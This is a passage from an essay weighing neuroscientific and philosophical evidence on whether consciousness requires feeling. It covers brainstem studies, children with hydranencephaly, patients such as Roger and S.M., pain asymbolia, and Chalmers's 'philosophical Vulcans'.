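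Part of the evidence that the brainstem generates feeling comes from people who can say what they feel. Solms mentions patients with no psychiatric illness who reported intense emotions, including sudden suicidal depression, for as long as surgeons electrically stimulated parts of the brainstem. Damasio and his colleagues scanned the brains of people experiencing intense fear, sadness, anger or joy, and found the strongest activity in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in the cortex. White reports that stimulating the cortex of awake patients tends to produce sensations, movements and memories much more reliably than emotions.

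All these people had a cortex, though, so the brainstem may have started a process that the cortex had to complete before they felt anything. Solms therefore also needs cases in which the cortex is missing.

Experimenters have removed the cortex from several kinds of animal. Rats that lose it soon after birth can later climb, swim, groom, play, defend themselves and mate, and the females can raise pups, though not quite normally. Cats that have lacked a cortex since infancy can find their way around by sight and touch, and Newen and Montemayor note that they can also learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze.

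Panksepp had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for thirty minutes. In each pair, one rat had lost its cortex at three days old and the other had undergone sham surgery. Twelve students mistook the rat without a cortex for the normal one, usually because it seemed more engaged and curious. White takes this to show that emotion is stronger when the cortex no longer restrains it. The result at least shows how normal such a rat looks. But a brain that loses its cortex so early may compensate, so the result is weaker evidence about animals that lose their cortex as adults.

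The closest human cases are children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres while the brainstem stays intact. Doctors have often assumed that these children are in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state* lists severe congenital malformations of the nervous system among the causes of that state. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and two colleagues published an assessment of four children born without a cortex and judged that all four were conscious. *When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) reports that the children showed signs of consciousness such as preferring some music to other music, responding to pain and distinguishing familiar people from strangers. Shewmon and his colleagues suspected that the usual diagnosis was what their paper's title calls a "self-fulfilling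 prophecy".

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers of children with hydranencephaly in 2003. He read more than 26,000 of its messages and kept about 1,200 that contained useful observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children, aged 10 months to 5 years, smiled and laughed, or arched their backs and cried. A familiar adult could lead a child step by step from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked switches to start favourite toys, and looked pleased when they succeeded.

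Merker was also struck by the children's absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding. Parents recognised these lapses and knew when the child was back; one parent described a daughter as "off talking with the angels". A parent would be unlikely to notice a child becoming absent if she had never seemed present. But the parents were noticing a change in responsiveness, which may not involve a lapse in experience.

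These observations have obvious weaknesses. They cover only nine children, five of whom Merker met. Merker had no comparison group, and he does not mention having anyone rate his videos without knowing the diagnosis. White acknowledges that brain scans cannot always confirm that the whole cortex is missing, so some of the children may have kept working cortical tissue. Seth agrees with Solms that we should not assume the children are unconscious, but calls it "a leap" to assume that they are conscious.

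Emotional expression is also a less reliable sign of feeling than it seems. People with pseudobulbar affect, which follows damage to the pathways the cortex uses to restrain emotional expression, may laugh uncontrollably while angry. White describes patients with Parkinson's disease who cried without feeling sad when doctors stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Others laughed under the same treatment and did feel amused. A brain can therefore produce laughter or tears with or without the matching emotion, and a child who cannot speak cannot tell us which is happening. Flexible behaviour, such as working a switch for a favourite toy, is harder to dismiss as mere expression, and these children probably do feel something.

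If the children are conscious, they can show that experience does not require a cortex, but not that it requires emotion. Observers judge them conscious largely because they look happy or distressed. A child who had experiences but no emotions would not smile, cry or play, so the same observers would probably call her vegetative. This method would therefore be unlikely to identify a child who was conscious without emotion, even if there were one.

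They also respond to tunes, voices and toys, so they may hear and see in some simple way as well as feel. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* allows for this. Merker, its author, uses "consciousness" to mean any experience, including a simple percept or a vague impulse to act. He thinks its function is to bring targets, actions and motivation together so that an animal can decide what to do next. Feeling is one part of this process. Solms borrows Merker's observations and his account of the midbrain, but adds the conclusion that feeling is the foundation of all other experience.

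### What the brainstem injuries take away

The most direct evidence about necessity comes from coma. In *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, Fischer, Boes, Demertzi and colleagues (2016) compared 12 brainstem injuries that caused coma with 24 that did not, to find the site where damage best distinguished the two groups. Solms cites them when he writes that damage to just two cubic millimetres reliably obliterates consciousness. But a very small site in this comparison does not mean that any patient had an injury that small.

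Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, found that coma-causing injuries overlapped most in an area that contains not only the parabrachial nucleus, which monitors the state of the body, but also the locus coeruleus, the upper raphe nuclei, two other cell groups and the fibres running between them. They concluded that injuries confined to the upper pons can cause coma even if the midbrain is undamaged. A 2025 review, *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, attributes coma to combined damage across the subcortical arousal network rather than to the loss of any one nucleus.

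So the injuries remove arousal and affect together, and seeing might depend on the first without depending on the second.

Solms tries to close this gap by arguing that cortical consciousness depends on brainstem consciousness, that brainstem consciousness is affective, and that affect is therefore the foundation. He describes the dependence as generally accepted, but neuroscientists generally accept a weaker claim, that cortical consciousness depends on brainstem activity. Someone who thinks the brainstem merely switches the cortex on can agree with that and deny that the brainstem has any consciousness of its own. If the children without a cortex are conscious, this view of the brainstem is wrong, but it still would not follow that a person with a working cortex needs brainstem feeling, as opposed to brainstem arousal, to see.

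A better test would remove affect and leave arousal in place. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think that damage to the periaqueductal grey does this. They report that animals with such damage stay awake but lose emotional expression, which one group of researchers calls an "affective blank stare". More extensive damage on both sides abolishes nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several species, and in a few recorded human cases. This is the most relevant evidence for the claim that experience requires feeling. However, an animal that could still see but no longer cared about anything would also lie still and stare, because the damage removes its reasons to act and therefore most of the behaviour from which an observer could infer experience.

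The evidence on the other side concerns the cortex. Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper drew on 750 operations for epilepsy, in which they removed large pieces of cortex while the patients were awake and talking. Merker reports that the removal never interrupted the patients' consciousness. This shows that none of those pieces is essential on its own, but each patient kept plenty of cortex. Merker agrees that massive damage to both sides usually leaves an adult in a vegetative state. Patients in this state show that wakefulness does not guarantee experience. Schiff (2005) describes them as alternating between an eyes-open "wakeful" appearance and an eyes-closed "sleep" state, with no evidence of awareness of themselves or their surroundings.

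Seth says that a large body of work finds that recovery from coma and the vegetative state is most closely associated with what happens in cortical networks. For example, *Functional Brain Network Topology Discriminates between Patients with Minimally Conscious State and Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome* reports that network topology distinguishes minimally conscious patients from those who are awake but unresponsive. If the brainstem were the source of consciousness and the cortex only elaborated it, one would expect recovery to be more closely associated with the brainstem.

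Merker replies that massive cortical damage inevitably disrupts brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* provides some support for this. It compared cortical injuries followed by prolonged (16), brief (91) or no (64) loss of consciousness. No single cortical location explained the difference, but the injuries that caused loss of consciousness tended to be at sites where, in healthy people, activity falls as activity in the back of the brainstem rises, and vice versa. An affect theorist can add that doctors usually recognise recovery by behaviour such as following a command, which needs a cortex whether or not feeling does. Both replies are reasonable, but they defend the importance of the brainstem without giving affect any special role.

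### First to evolve or always required

Recent authors who agree about the brainstem draw different conclusions about affect. Sal-Sarria and colleagues treat it as required. In their view, the reticular activating system keeps the brain awake and the periaqueductal grey adds pleasure or displeasure, without which arousal is not experience. This is a change of emphasis for Solms, a co-author, who argued in 2019 that arousal feels like something in itself. Sal-Sarria and colleagues also suggest that a primitive form of feeling is present in the last three months of pregnancy, when both systems are fairly mature but the cortex is not. However, they define consciousness at the outset as experience grounded in the capacity to feel, and that definition does not settle whether a being could see without feeling good or bad.

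Newen and Montemayor make a more modest claim. They think the first consciousness to evolve was basic arousal, meaning sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other simple affective states without focused attention. If you touch a hot stove, your hand pulls back before you feel any pain, so the pain must have some other use. They suggest it makes you protect the hand while it heals, and teaches you after a single accident to avoid other things that hurt. Everyday attentive experience came later and needs the cortex. They say the later forms of consciousness are based on the earlier one, which might mean that no animal could have reached attentive experience without first having feelings. They do not claim that every attentive experience must feel good or bad.

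White argues that the cortex restrains emotion but doesn't create it. He could be right about where affect comes from even if some experiences contained no affect.

Even if affect was the first form of experience, that would not make it necessary for experience now. The earliest vertebrates had gills, and people live without them. Showing that affect is still required would take evidence that other experience stops when affect does. Solms's research on dreaming comes close to a test. White reports that patients with damage to a dopamine pathway that corresponds to Panksepp's SEEKING system stopped dreaming entirely, although the sleep stage most associated with dreams was normal. If SEEKING is the default feeling behind all experience, one might expect these patients to lose waking experience too. Presumably they did not, since researchers usually learn that patients have stopped dreaming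 by asking them. The patients therefore appear to have lost only one kind of experience, though the damage may have spared enough of the system to sustain waking experience, and people can also have dreams and forget them.

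## What people with damaged emotion systems still experience

If all experience depends on feeling, a person who lost every feeling should also stop seeing and hearing. In the best-known cases of injury to the parts of the brain that neuroscientists most often associate with emotion, the patients are all conscious. But the injuries mostly did not take away their feelings, so these cases are not strong evidence against the theory.

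### Roger and the ice water

Roger was 28 when a herpes virus infected his brain and destroyed most of his limbic system, a group of structures linked with emotion and memory. He lost his whole amygdala and most of two regions of cortex, 90 per cent of the insula and 99 per cent of the anterior cingulate. Brain scans reliably show activity in both regions when people are in pain. Many researchers think this activity makes pain unpleasant, rather than determining its strength or location. Some also claim that people cannot be aware of any emotion without the front of the insula. If either view is right, Roger should suffer much less from pain than other people do, or not at all.

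In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) tested this when he was 55. On four days he put a hand into water at 0 °C and kept it there for as long as he could. Before each trial he put the same hand into warm water. A curtain hid his hand, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He used a slider to rate the strength of the pain on some trials and its unpleasantness on others. Because he has severe amnesia, the experimenters repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

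Roger kept his hand in ice water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain rating reached the top of the scale in three of the four trials, and in the other it reached 8.7 out of 10 shortly before he pulled his hand out. A coder who watched silent video without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain on his face about a third of the time in ice water and never in warm water. He also shouted a lot. He could easily distinguish between how painful something is and how much it bothers him. When an interviewer asked for an example of a pain that doesn't bother him, he mentioned pricking his finger for his diabetes tests, which hurts but has to be done.

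Because the healthy men in the comparison were 29 years old on average, it is unclear whether the injury made Roger more sensitive to pain. But he plainly feels pain and hates it. Feinstein and colleagues suspect that the missing areas normally help to limit pain. They point out that surgeons have sometimes damaged part of the anterior cingulate on purpose to relieve chronic pain. But only two studies had tested such a patient with carefully measured heat or cold, and in both the patient's ratings of pain and unpleasantness went up.

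A defender of the insula's role can point to the 10 per cent of it that Roger kept. According to *Herpes Simplex Encephalitis*, on the How Emotions Are Made website, the neuroscientist Bud Craig argues that Roger and similar patients may still have some working tissue at the front of the insula. Feinstein and colleagues reply that the surviving tissue almost certainly does not work. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) had already reported scans of Roger in which this tissue no longer seemed to communicate with the rest of his brain.

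Another possibility is that his brain rewired itself in the decades after the infection, and that in most people the insula does produce the unpleasantness of pain. Feinstein and colleagues think rewiring is quite likely. They add, correctly, that if other tissue can take over this function, the insula is not necessary for it. Damage to the early visual areas, by contrast, tends to leave people permanently without visual awareness.

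Roger also remained aware of himself, although some of the same researchers had previously attributed self-awareness to the insula. Philippi and colleagues tested three levels of it. For the most basic level, an experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose and brought him back to a mirror 15 minutes later, when his amnesia would keep him from remembering the touch. He also looked for himself in photographs spanning fifty years of his life, and took a tickling test to see whether he could feel the difference between his own actions and someone else's. Other tasks tested how he saw his own personality and whether he could reflect on his own mind. They concluded that his self-recognition and his sense of being the one who acts were preserved, and that his self-concept and capacity for introspection were largely intact. The main gap was in his knowledge of his own past, because of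 the amnesia. He cannot live alone, but Feinstein told Live Science that a layperson meeting him would have no idea that anything was wrong.

Roger lost smell, taste and much of his memory. Smell and taste are content conditions, like MS's colour vision. Roger did not lose affect, so his case can't show that experience is possible without it, but it does refute a claim about where in the brain feeling happens. His injury largely spared the brainstem, as Solms and Damasio would expect in someone who still suffers. It also spared the thalamus and most of the cortex at the back of the brain, and any of these areas might be essential to his pain.

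### Patient B and S.M.

A patient known as B had the same infection in 1975, at age 48, and it completely destroyed his insula on both sides. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel found in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* that he still had feelings. They suggest that structures below the cortex produce basic feelings, and that the cortex mostly connects those feelings with decision-making and imagination.

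B has no remaining insula for Craig to appeal to, but Feinstein and colleagues describe the reports of his pain as anecdotal. They measured Roger's pain carefully, though he does have some insula left. Together, the two cases make it very unlikely that human feeling requires the insula. They are much weaker evidence that feeling comes from below the cortex, since both men had a great deal of cortex left.

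S.M. is the best-known example of someone who lost a particular emotion, in her case fear. A rare genetic illness, Urbach–Wiethe disease, destroyed her amygdala on both sides of her brain. Researchers in Iowa took her to an exotic pet shop, where she held a snake and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones, although she had always told them she hated snakes. A haunted house and a series of horror films did not frighten her either. But films chosen to make people sad, angry, disgusted or happy affected her much as they affect other people.

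S.M., who for years had seemed unable to feel fear, panicked when researchers asked her to take a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. A single breath is harmless but makes people feel that they are suffocating. Twin sisters with the same disease and similar damage also panicked, but only three of twelve healthy volunteers did. Snakes and horror films reach the brain through the eyes and ears, whereas carbon dioxide changes the chemistry of the blood, and that change can apparently cause terror without an amygdala.

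S.M., like LM with her motion vision, lost less than it first seemed. She can feel fear, but not in response to most of the things that frighten other people. Tests using only snakes, spiders and films would not have revealed that she could panic. Her case shows that someone can be fully conscious while almost never being afraid, so fear of outside threats is a content condition.

### The reports of pain asymbolia

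In 1928 the neurologists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who seemed to feel pain but not to mind it. They called this pain asymbolia. Klein and Duval (2023) explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome* that "asymbolia" was already a term for failing to connect a word or a sensation with its meaning, so the name suggests that these patients feel pain but don't grasp what it means.

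The condition is very rare, with about 30 reported cases according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Most of the patients had damage around the insula and the neighbouring parietal cortex, usually after a stroke or tumour.

In the most systematic study, from 1988, Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues examined six patients soon after their strokes. The researchers pricked and pinched them, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, bent their joints too far and applied painful heat. According to Bain's *Pains that Don't Hurt* (2014), none of the patients pulled away or grimaced, and some smiled or laughed. They weren't angry with the people hurting them. Yet, like anyone else, they sweated and their hearts sped up, so their bodies were registering the injury.

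Berthier's group also gave three of the six patients electric shocks of increasing strength. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, report that the patients first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, about 30 per cent higher than the 3.9 for five healthy people. With so few people, that difference could be chance. The groups differed much more in tolerance. The gap between the shock they first called painful and the one they called intolerable was over 600 per cent larger in the patients than in the healthy group.

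These patients describe their pain in very different ways. One patient in a 1937 report said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". Schilder and Stengel's original patient, after a prick on the hand, said that it hurt but she didn't know what it was, and wondered whether it was her heart. Two patients in their later series of ten remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report, two patients denied that a pin hurt even when it drew blood.

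Many of the patients also had aphasia, a disorder of language. Five of Schilder and Stengel's ten patients recovered from asymbolia, at about the same time as they recovered from aphasia. It is risky to base a theory of pain on how patients with aphasia answer questions like "Does that hurt?", because they may have misunderstood the question.

Asymbolia affects more than pain. Bain collects cases of patients who put their fingers into flames, pushed objects under their own eyelids, and did nothing when an examiner came at them with a hammer or a knife. One recognised the sound of a lorry's horn but did not get out of its way. Most of Berthier's patients also did nothing when he warned them he was about to hurt them. But Bain notes that some asymbolic patients showed evidence of negative emotions, and that one drank when thirsty.

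It is unclear what part the insula plays in asymbolia. All six of Berthier's patients had insula damage on one side, but Roger, who lost nearly all of his insula on both sides, is if anything too sensitive to pain. Feinstein and colleagues point out that the strokes usually damaged nearby areas as well, and that no later study has reproduced the link between insula damage and asymbolia. Timing may also matter, because Berthier saw his patients soon after their strokes, when their brains had had little time to adapt, whereas Feinstein and colleagues tested Roger 27 years after his infection. Either way, a scan showing insula damage is not enough to conclude that a patient has stopped minding pain.

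### Four readings of asymbolia

Nikola Grahek, who brought asymbolia to philosophers' attention, thinks that ordinary pain has several parts, including a sensation and its unpleasantness. Asymbolic patients have lost the unpleasantness, and he considers them the only clear example of pain without painfulness. Patients who have had a lobotomy or taken morphine also say that they don't mind their pain, but according to Aydede's review of *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Grahek thinks they do find it unpleasant. They wince and complain when they attend to it, but they no longer worry about it.

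Grahek also cites a man who seems to have had the opposite problem, after a stroke damaged the brain area that registers touch on his left side. When researchers aimed a painfully hot laser at his left hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it, but he would not call it hot, burning or painful. If the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness can each occur without the other, they are probably separate processes. But this is only one man, and he may have felt an ordinary pain that he couldn't locate or describe.

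In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein (2015) proposes that people with pain asymbolia have lost the capacity to care about their own bodies. He disagrees with Grahek because a missing part of pain would explain why a patient doesn't mind a pinprick, but not why he ignores a lorry. People who have never felt pain still get out of the way of lorries. Klein thinks pain is a command to protect some part of the body, such as an order to keep weight off a sprained ankle. The asymbolic patient receives the order but it has no authority for him, as if he heard a policeman shout "Stop!" and assumed it was meant for someone else.

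Klein compares asymbolia with depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves and their experiences. Gerrans develops the comparison and suggests that people with asymbolia feel pain as happening in their bodies but not as their own.

Bain accepts that the patients no longer care about their bodies but thinks this explanation is incomplete. As he reads Klein, the pain is as unpleasant as ever and merely fails to motivate the patient. That doesn't explain why the patient says it isn't unpleasant and doesn't even wince. Bain argues that pain is unpleasant because it presents damage to your body as bad, and that damage can seem bad to you in this way only if you care about your body. He compares this to watching a rock fall towards a vase. You will be afraid for the vase only if you care about it, although you see and understand what is about to happen either way. Likewise,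 a patient who has stopped caring about his body can feel that it is being damaged without feeling that this is bad.

Bain also has to explain why a patient who doesn't care about his body still drinks when he is thirsty. He suggests that caring whether your body gets damaged may be separate from caring whether its needs are met, and that the injury removes only the first kind of caring. That is possible, but he offers no independent evidence for it.

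Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolic patients are in pain at all. They rely mainly on the inconsistent testimony and the aphasia, but they also think Grahek contradicts himself by claiming both that pain by its nature includes unpleasantness and that these patients feel pain that isn't unpleasant. They conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several disorders rather than a single condition, and that what patients experience may differ considerably between those disorders.

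Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that the contradiction arises only if pain has a strict definition. Pain might be typically unpleasant just as humans typically have kidneys, and someone who has none and lives on dialysis is still human. They agree that the reports are few and ambiguous, but point out that a single well-documented patient is enough to show that pain can occur without being unpleasant, and that some of the patients had no aphasia. Perhaps doctors should not have diagnosed asymbolia in the patients who never say that anything hurts.

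This last suggestion is reasonable, but if only people who say that it hurts count as asymbolic, then it is true by definition that asymbolic patients say so, and no longer a discovery about them. The suggestion also leaves fewer cases, and the best of those date from nearly forty years ago or earlier.

Whether experience needs feeling does not depend on who is right about the word "pain". Griffith and Kind agree that the patients feel something when a pin goes in, can tell sharp from dull, and don't suffer from it. If so, a sensation that nearly everyone hates can occur without being unpleasant. Only Klein, as Bain reads him, denies this.

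Patients with asymbolia still have affect. A man who laughs while someone pinches him is presumably enjoying himself, or at least in a good mood. So asymbolia does not refute even the strong claim that every conscious state feels good or bad to some degree, because defenders of that claim can say that the pinch felt neutral or even funny while the man's overall mood was cheerful. Refuting the claim would require a patient who felt the pinch but felt neither good nor bad about anything.

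### People who feel little pain or pleasure

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, discovered in her sixties that she was unusual when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that most people find very painful. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled burning. Geneticists found two changes in her DNA that seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

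Unlike the asymbolic patients, Cameron mostly does not feel pain. She seems to have been like this all her life, so her case bears on what people need to become conscious, not only on what they need to stay conscious. People with congenital analgesia are an even clearer example, since they have never felt pain at all. Aydede notes that they can usually still feel a cut as sharp or a surface as very warm, and that many of them injure themselves so badly that they die young. Pain is extremely useful, but a person can develop a conscious mind without it. These cases don't show that a person could do so without any affect, since Cameron, for example, describes herself as happy.

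Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure, and is common in depression and schizophrenia. Someone with severe anhedonia may taste a favourite meal perfectly well but get no pleasure from it. Depressed people are often miserable, though, so their anhedonia is not a clear example of sensory experience without affect. The loss of pleasure is also often only partial. In several studies, depressed people rated sugar water about as pleasant as other people did. Many of them seem to lack the expectation that something will be enjoyable, or the drive to seek it out. A few brain-injured patients lose nearly all spontaneous drive and much of their emotion, but their main problem is one of volition.

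Some people say they feel nothing, good or bad. These reports could support the view that experience doesn't need feeling, but they are hard to interpret. People often describe the numbness itself as horrible, which means they still feel bad about it. Others may have faint feelings that seem like nothing compared with what they remember.

They may also have feelings that they cannot identify. People with alexithymia have difficulty recognising and describing their own emotions. Before a job interview, a man with alexithymia might feel dreadful, notice that his stomach hurts and his hands are sweating, and conclude that he has eaten something bad rather than that he is nervous. In Russell's terms, he has the core affect but hasn't labelled it as nervousness. People who fill in the most widely used alexithymia questionnaire rate how far they agree that they have feelings they can't quite identify,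 a statement that presupposes they have feelings.

Some people who score high on alexithymia questionnaires may really feel less, while others feel as much as anyone but can't say what they feel. The questionnaires cannot easily distinguish the two groups. Neither can measures of heart rate and sweating, because the body can react when the person feels nothing. Researchers can ask simpler questions, such as whether the person would like the present moment to stop or to go on. A person who answers readily and consistently probably feels good or bad, even without a name for the feeling. If they have no preference, they may feel neither, or they may have trouble noticing these feelings too.

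### Adding the losses together

S.M. can do without fear of snakes, people with congenital analgesia can do without pain, and some people with depression can apparently do without most pleasure. If each kind of feeling is dispensable on its own, all of them might be dispensable at once, but these separate cases don't establish that.

As with the four capacities, the fact that different people have lost different feelings doesn't show that one person could lose them all. Cameron feels little pain or anxiety but plenty of happiness, and a man who enjoys nothing may still feel miserable.

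So particular emotions, and the unpleasantness of particular sensations, are content conditions. These cases do not settle whether affect as a whole is an existence condition, because none of the patients has lost all of it. They are not evidence that it is one either, because someone who thinks seeing does not depend on affect would also expect Roger to see, and would not be surprised that he hates ice water.

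## Whether experience without pleasure or displeasure is possible

No known patient has lost all feeling, so philosophers use imagined cases. Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They see, hear, think and act, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. The Vulcans on television are different because they presumably feel pain and have emotions they have learned to control. A philosophical Vulcan would never eat something just because it tasted good, but she might work for years on a scientific problem because she judged it important.

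She has two predecessors. In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Aldebaranians, who have sensations, beliefs and thoughts but no affect, and used them to examine how affect relates to desire. In 1999 Peter Carruthers imagined Phenumb, who is only partly a Vulcan because he feels pain but has no feelings connected with his desires.

When imagining a Vulcan, it is easy to leave in some pleasure or displeasure. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies borrows Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who has lost all sensation to a strong anaesthetic but is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased about that, or feel drawn to anything or put off by it. People with anhedonia and people like Jo Cameron still have some good or bad feelings, so they are not Vulcans either.

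If Vulcans are possible, not every conscious being needs affect. Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that they are possible.

### Neutral moments and the zero point

His first reason is that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem to leave us indifferent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives tying your shoes and checking the mail as possible examples. His second reason is that feelings range from bad to good, and he finds it hard to deny that there is a neutral point between them.

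Even if tying your shoes feels neither good nor bad, perhaps only a being with the capacity to feel good or bad can experience it at all. The person tying her shoes has that capacity, since she could be delighted or miserable a minute later. Chalmers could reply that if one minute can be neutral, so can a whole life. But someone who had only ever had neutral minutes might still scream if she burned her hand, whereas a Vulcan would not, because it lacks the capacity to feel good or bad.

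The argument from the neutral point has the same weakness. Feelings can reach zero, but this does not show that a being without the capacity for feeling could have experiences. A neutral moment in a human life may be like a kitchen scale that reads zero because it is empty, while a Vulcan would be like a chopping board, which has no reading at all.

It is also unclear whether anyone feels neutral for long. *Does Neutral Affect Exist?* (Gasper, Spencer and Hu, 2019) cites work suggesting that people experience the absence of something good as bad and the absence of something bad as good. If so, we may pass through the neutral point without staying there. And someone who is enjoying her coffee while her knee aches might call her mood neutral overall, even though she feels both pleasure and displeasure.

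### What people report

Gasper and her co-authors review studies that asked people how neutral they felt. In three experiments on social rejection, participants in the control groups rated feelings such as "indifferent", "emotionless" and "so-so" from 1 to 7. Their neutral feelings averaged 3.50, 3.02 and 3.05, and their positive feelings averaged 2.69, 3.31 and 3.31. Only the first difference was statistically clear. In other studies, people who looked at neutral photographs or videos reported more neutral feeling than good or bad feeling.

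These averages don't show that anyone felt neither good nor bad. On average, the participants who reported neutral feelings also reported some positive ones. Gasper and colleagues define neutral affect as a feeling of nothing in particular, which can accompany other feelings. For example, a parent may not care either way about going to the park but be happy that her child wants her to come. Some participants reported feeling strongly negative and neutral at the same time. So neutral affect in this sense differs from Chalmers's neutral point, where good and bad feeling are both absent.

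One experiment tested whether people feel neutral affect. Participants looked at positive, negative or neutral pictures, did a task that was either mentally demanding or not, and rated their feelings. Those who had seen neutral pictures reported less neutral feeling if their task was demanding. Gasper and colleagues conclude that neutral affect takes up working memory, because otherwise the task would have had no experience to weaken. Another explanation is that the demanding task made people feel strained, so they no longer felt "nothing in particular". If Gasper and colleagues are right, a neutral moment contains a kind of affect, so it is not an example of experience without affect.

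In a diary study, American and Japanese students reported four times a day whether they had felt any emotion in the past three hours. About 7 per cent of the Americans, and of the Japanese students in America, said they had not, compared with 22 per cent of the Japanese students in Japan. The difference may partly reflect how much emotion people in each country expect to have. Someone can also go three hours without what she would call an emotion and still have a backache or be in a mildly good mood.

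These studies make it unlikely that everyone always feels noticeably good or bad, but they can't rule out a faint background feeling that people overlook when they fill in a questionnaire.

### A feeling behind every experience

Duncan and Barrett (2007), in *Affect is a form of cognition*, maintain that affect is always in the background and that no thought occurs without it. They describe core affect, the blend of pleasantness and energy that Russell wrote about, as a continuous stream of changes in the body and nervous system that reflects how events are affecting a person. They compare core affect to a barometer and the feelings people report to its readings.

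Duncan and Barrett infer, mainly from how the brain is connected, that affect is part of every conscious percept. The circuits for core affect link what you see with its effect on your body. They can influence vision through the amygdala, which sends signals back to every stage of one of the main visual pathways, including the earliest. They also act through the brainstem and the basal forebrain, which help determine which groups of neurons fire together to form a conscious percept. Core affect therefore helps to select what you become aware of.

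This inference seems hasty, because something can help cause an experience without being part of it. Duncan and Barrett themselves say that affect can influence perception when people can't feel its influence, and an unfelt influence does not make an experience pleasant or unpleasant. The amygdala's contribution, at least, does not seem essential, because S.M. has no working amygdala and still sees snakes and films.

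Duncan and Barrett also appeal to patients with blindsight, who can detect objects that they say they cannot see. They suggest that these patients lack visual experience because their perception lacks affect. But even if their perception lacks affect, their brain injury may have removed affect and visual experience separately. Duncan and Barrett also sometimes claim only that core affect is necessary for *normal* conscious experience, which leaves open the possibility that a Vulcan has conscious experience that isn't normal.

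Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience as it seems from the inside, have reached a similar view without relying on evidence about the brain. Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that we are always in some mood, and that the flat state in which we seem to have none is also a mood. This is partly right, since boredom can make a whole afternoon seem dull. But if a flat, indifferent state counts as a mood, we can always be in a mood without always feeling good or bad. Similarly, if neutral states count as affect, the claim that all experience involves affect is compatible with every report of neutrality, but it no longer implies that all experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

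Another objection to Vulcans is that thinking may always involve experiences that feel good or bad. A Vulcan working on a proof would presumably feel curiosity, effort, and a sense of ease when the steps fit together, and perhaps all of these are pleasant or unpleasant. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, agrees that human thinking is full of such experiences, but doubts that anyone can show that all thinking must be. Even if someone could, this would rule out only Vulcans who think, and a being that just looked at things would still be possible.

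### Wanting without liking

Chalmers argues that a being without affect could still want things. He cites Kent Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking", which neuroscientists attribute to different brain systems. A smoker, for example, might badly want a cigarette that he knows he won't enjoy.

The smoker's case doesn't quite show that a Vulcan could want things. His craving probably feels bad, so he has affect even though he takes no pleasure in smoking. He can also enjoy other things, whereas a Vulcan can't enjoy anything. Chalmers argues that if motivation can occur without affect, it is hard to see why it could not in principle occur in a being with no capacity for affect. That is plausible if the systems for motivation and affect are independent, but the motivational system might work without the affective one on particular occasions and still need it to develop.

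Chalmers also thinks that some desires come from judgements of value instead of feelings, such as his own desire to advance science. Smithies doubts that a judgement is enough, and uses Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on radios deliberately and would stop if he believed that the button was wired to explosives. Radioman's disposition gives him no reason to turn them on, whereas someone who wants gin rather than vodka has some reason to order gin. Smithies thinks Radioman lacks a disposition to feel attracted to the idea of turning on radios. Believing that it was valuable would not help, because an unjustified belief gives him no reason, and a justified one only passes on reasons he already has. Chalmers objects that a similar argument would apply to beliefs about mathematics, which can be justified in several familiar ways.

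But Smithies accepts that Radioman pursues a goal without any feeling about it. He denies only that this amounts to desire, so his argument does not show that Vulcans are impossible. Kant went further in his lectures on metaphysics, suggesting that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know objects without being moved by them. A being without affect might have no reason to act, but it doesn't follow that it would have no experiences.

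### The blob and what imagination can show

A Vulcan has a complex mind, so it is hard to be sure that we have imagined her without any feeling. Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, imagines a much simpler creature, alone in its universe, whose only experience is of slight brightness. Chalmers discusses a similar creature, a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional ones of brightness. Smithies describes a blob with a somewhat richer mind. It drifts along the seabed and may think "That is red", but it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival.

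The brightness blob would be the clearest example of experience without affect, and its description contains no obvious contradiction. But it is hard to know whether we have imagined it. When you picture a dim glow, you are in some mood, and ignoring the mood does not remove it. You may have pictured brightness without thinking about how it feels, rather than brightness that feels neither good nor bad.

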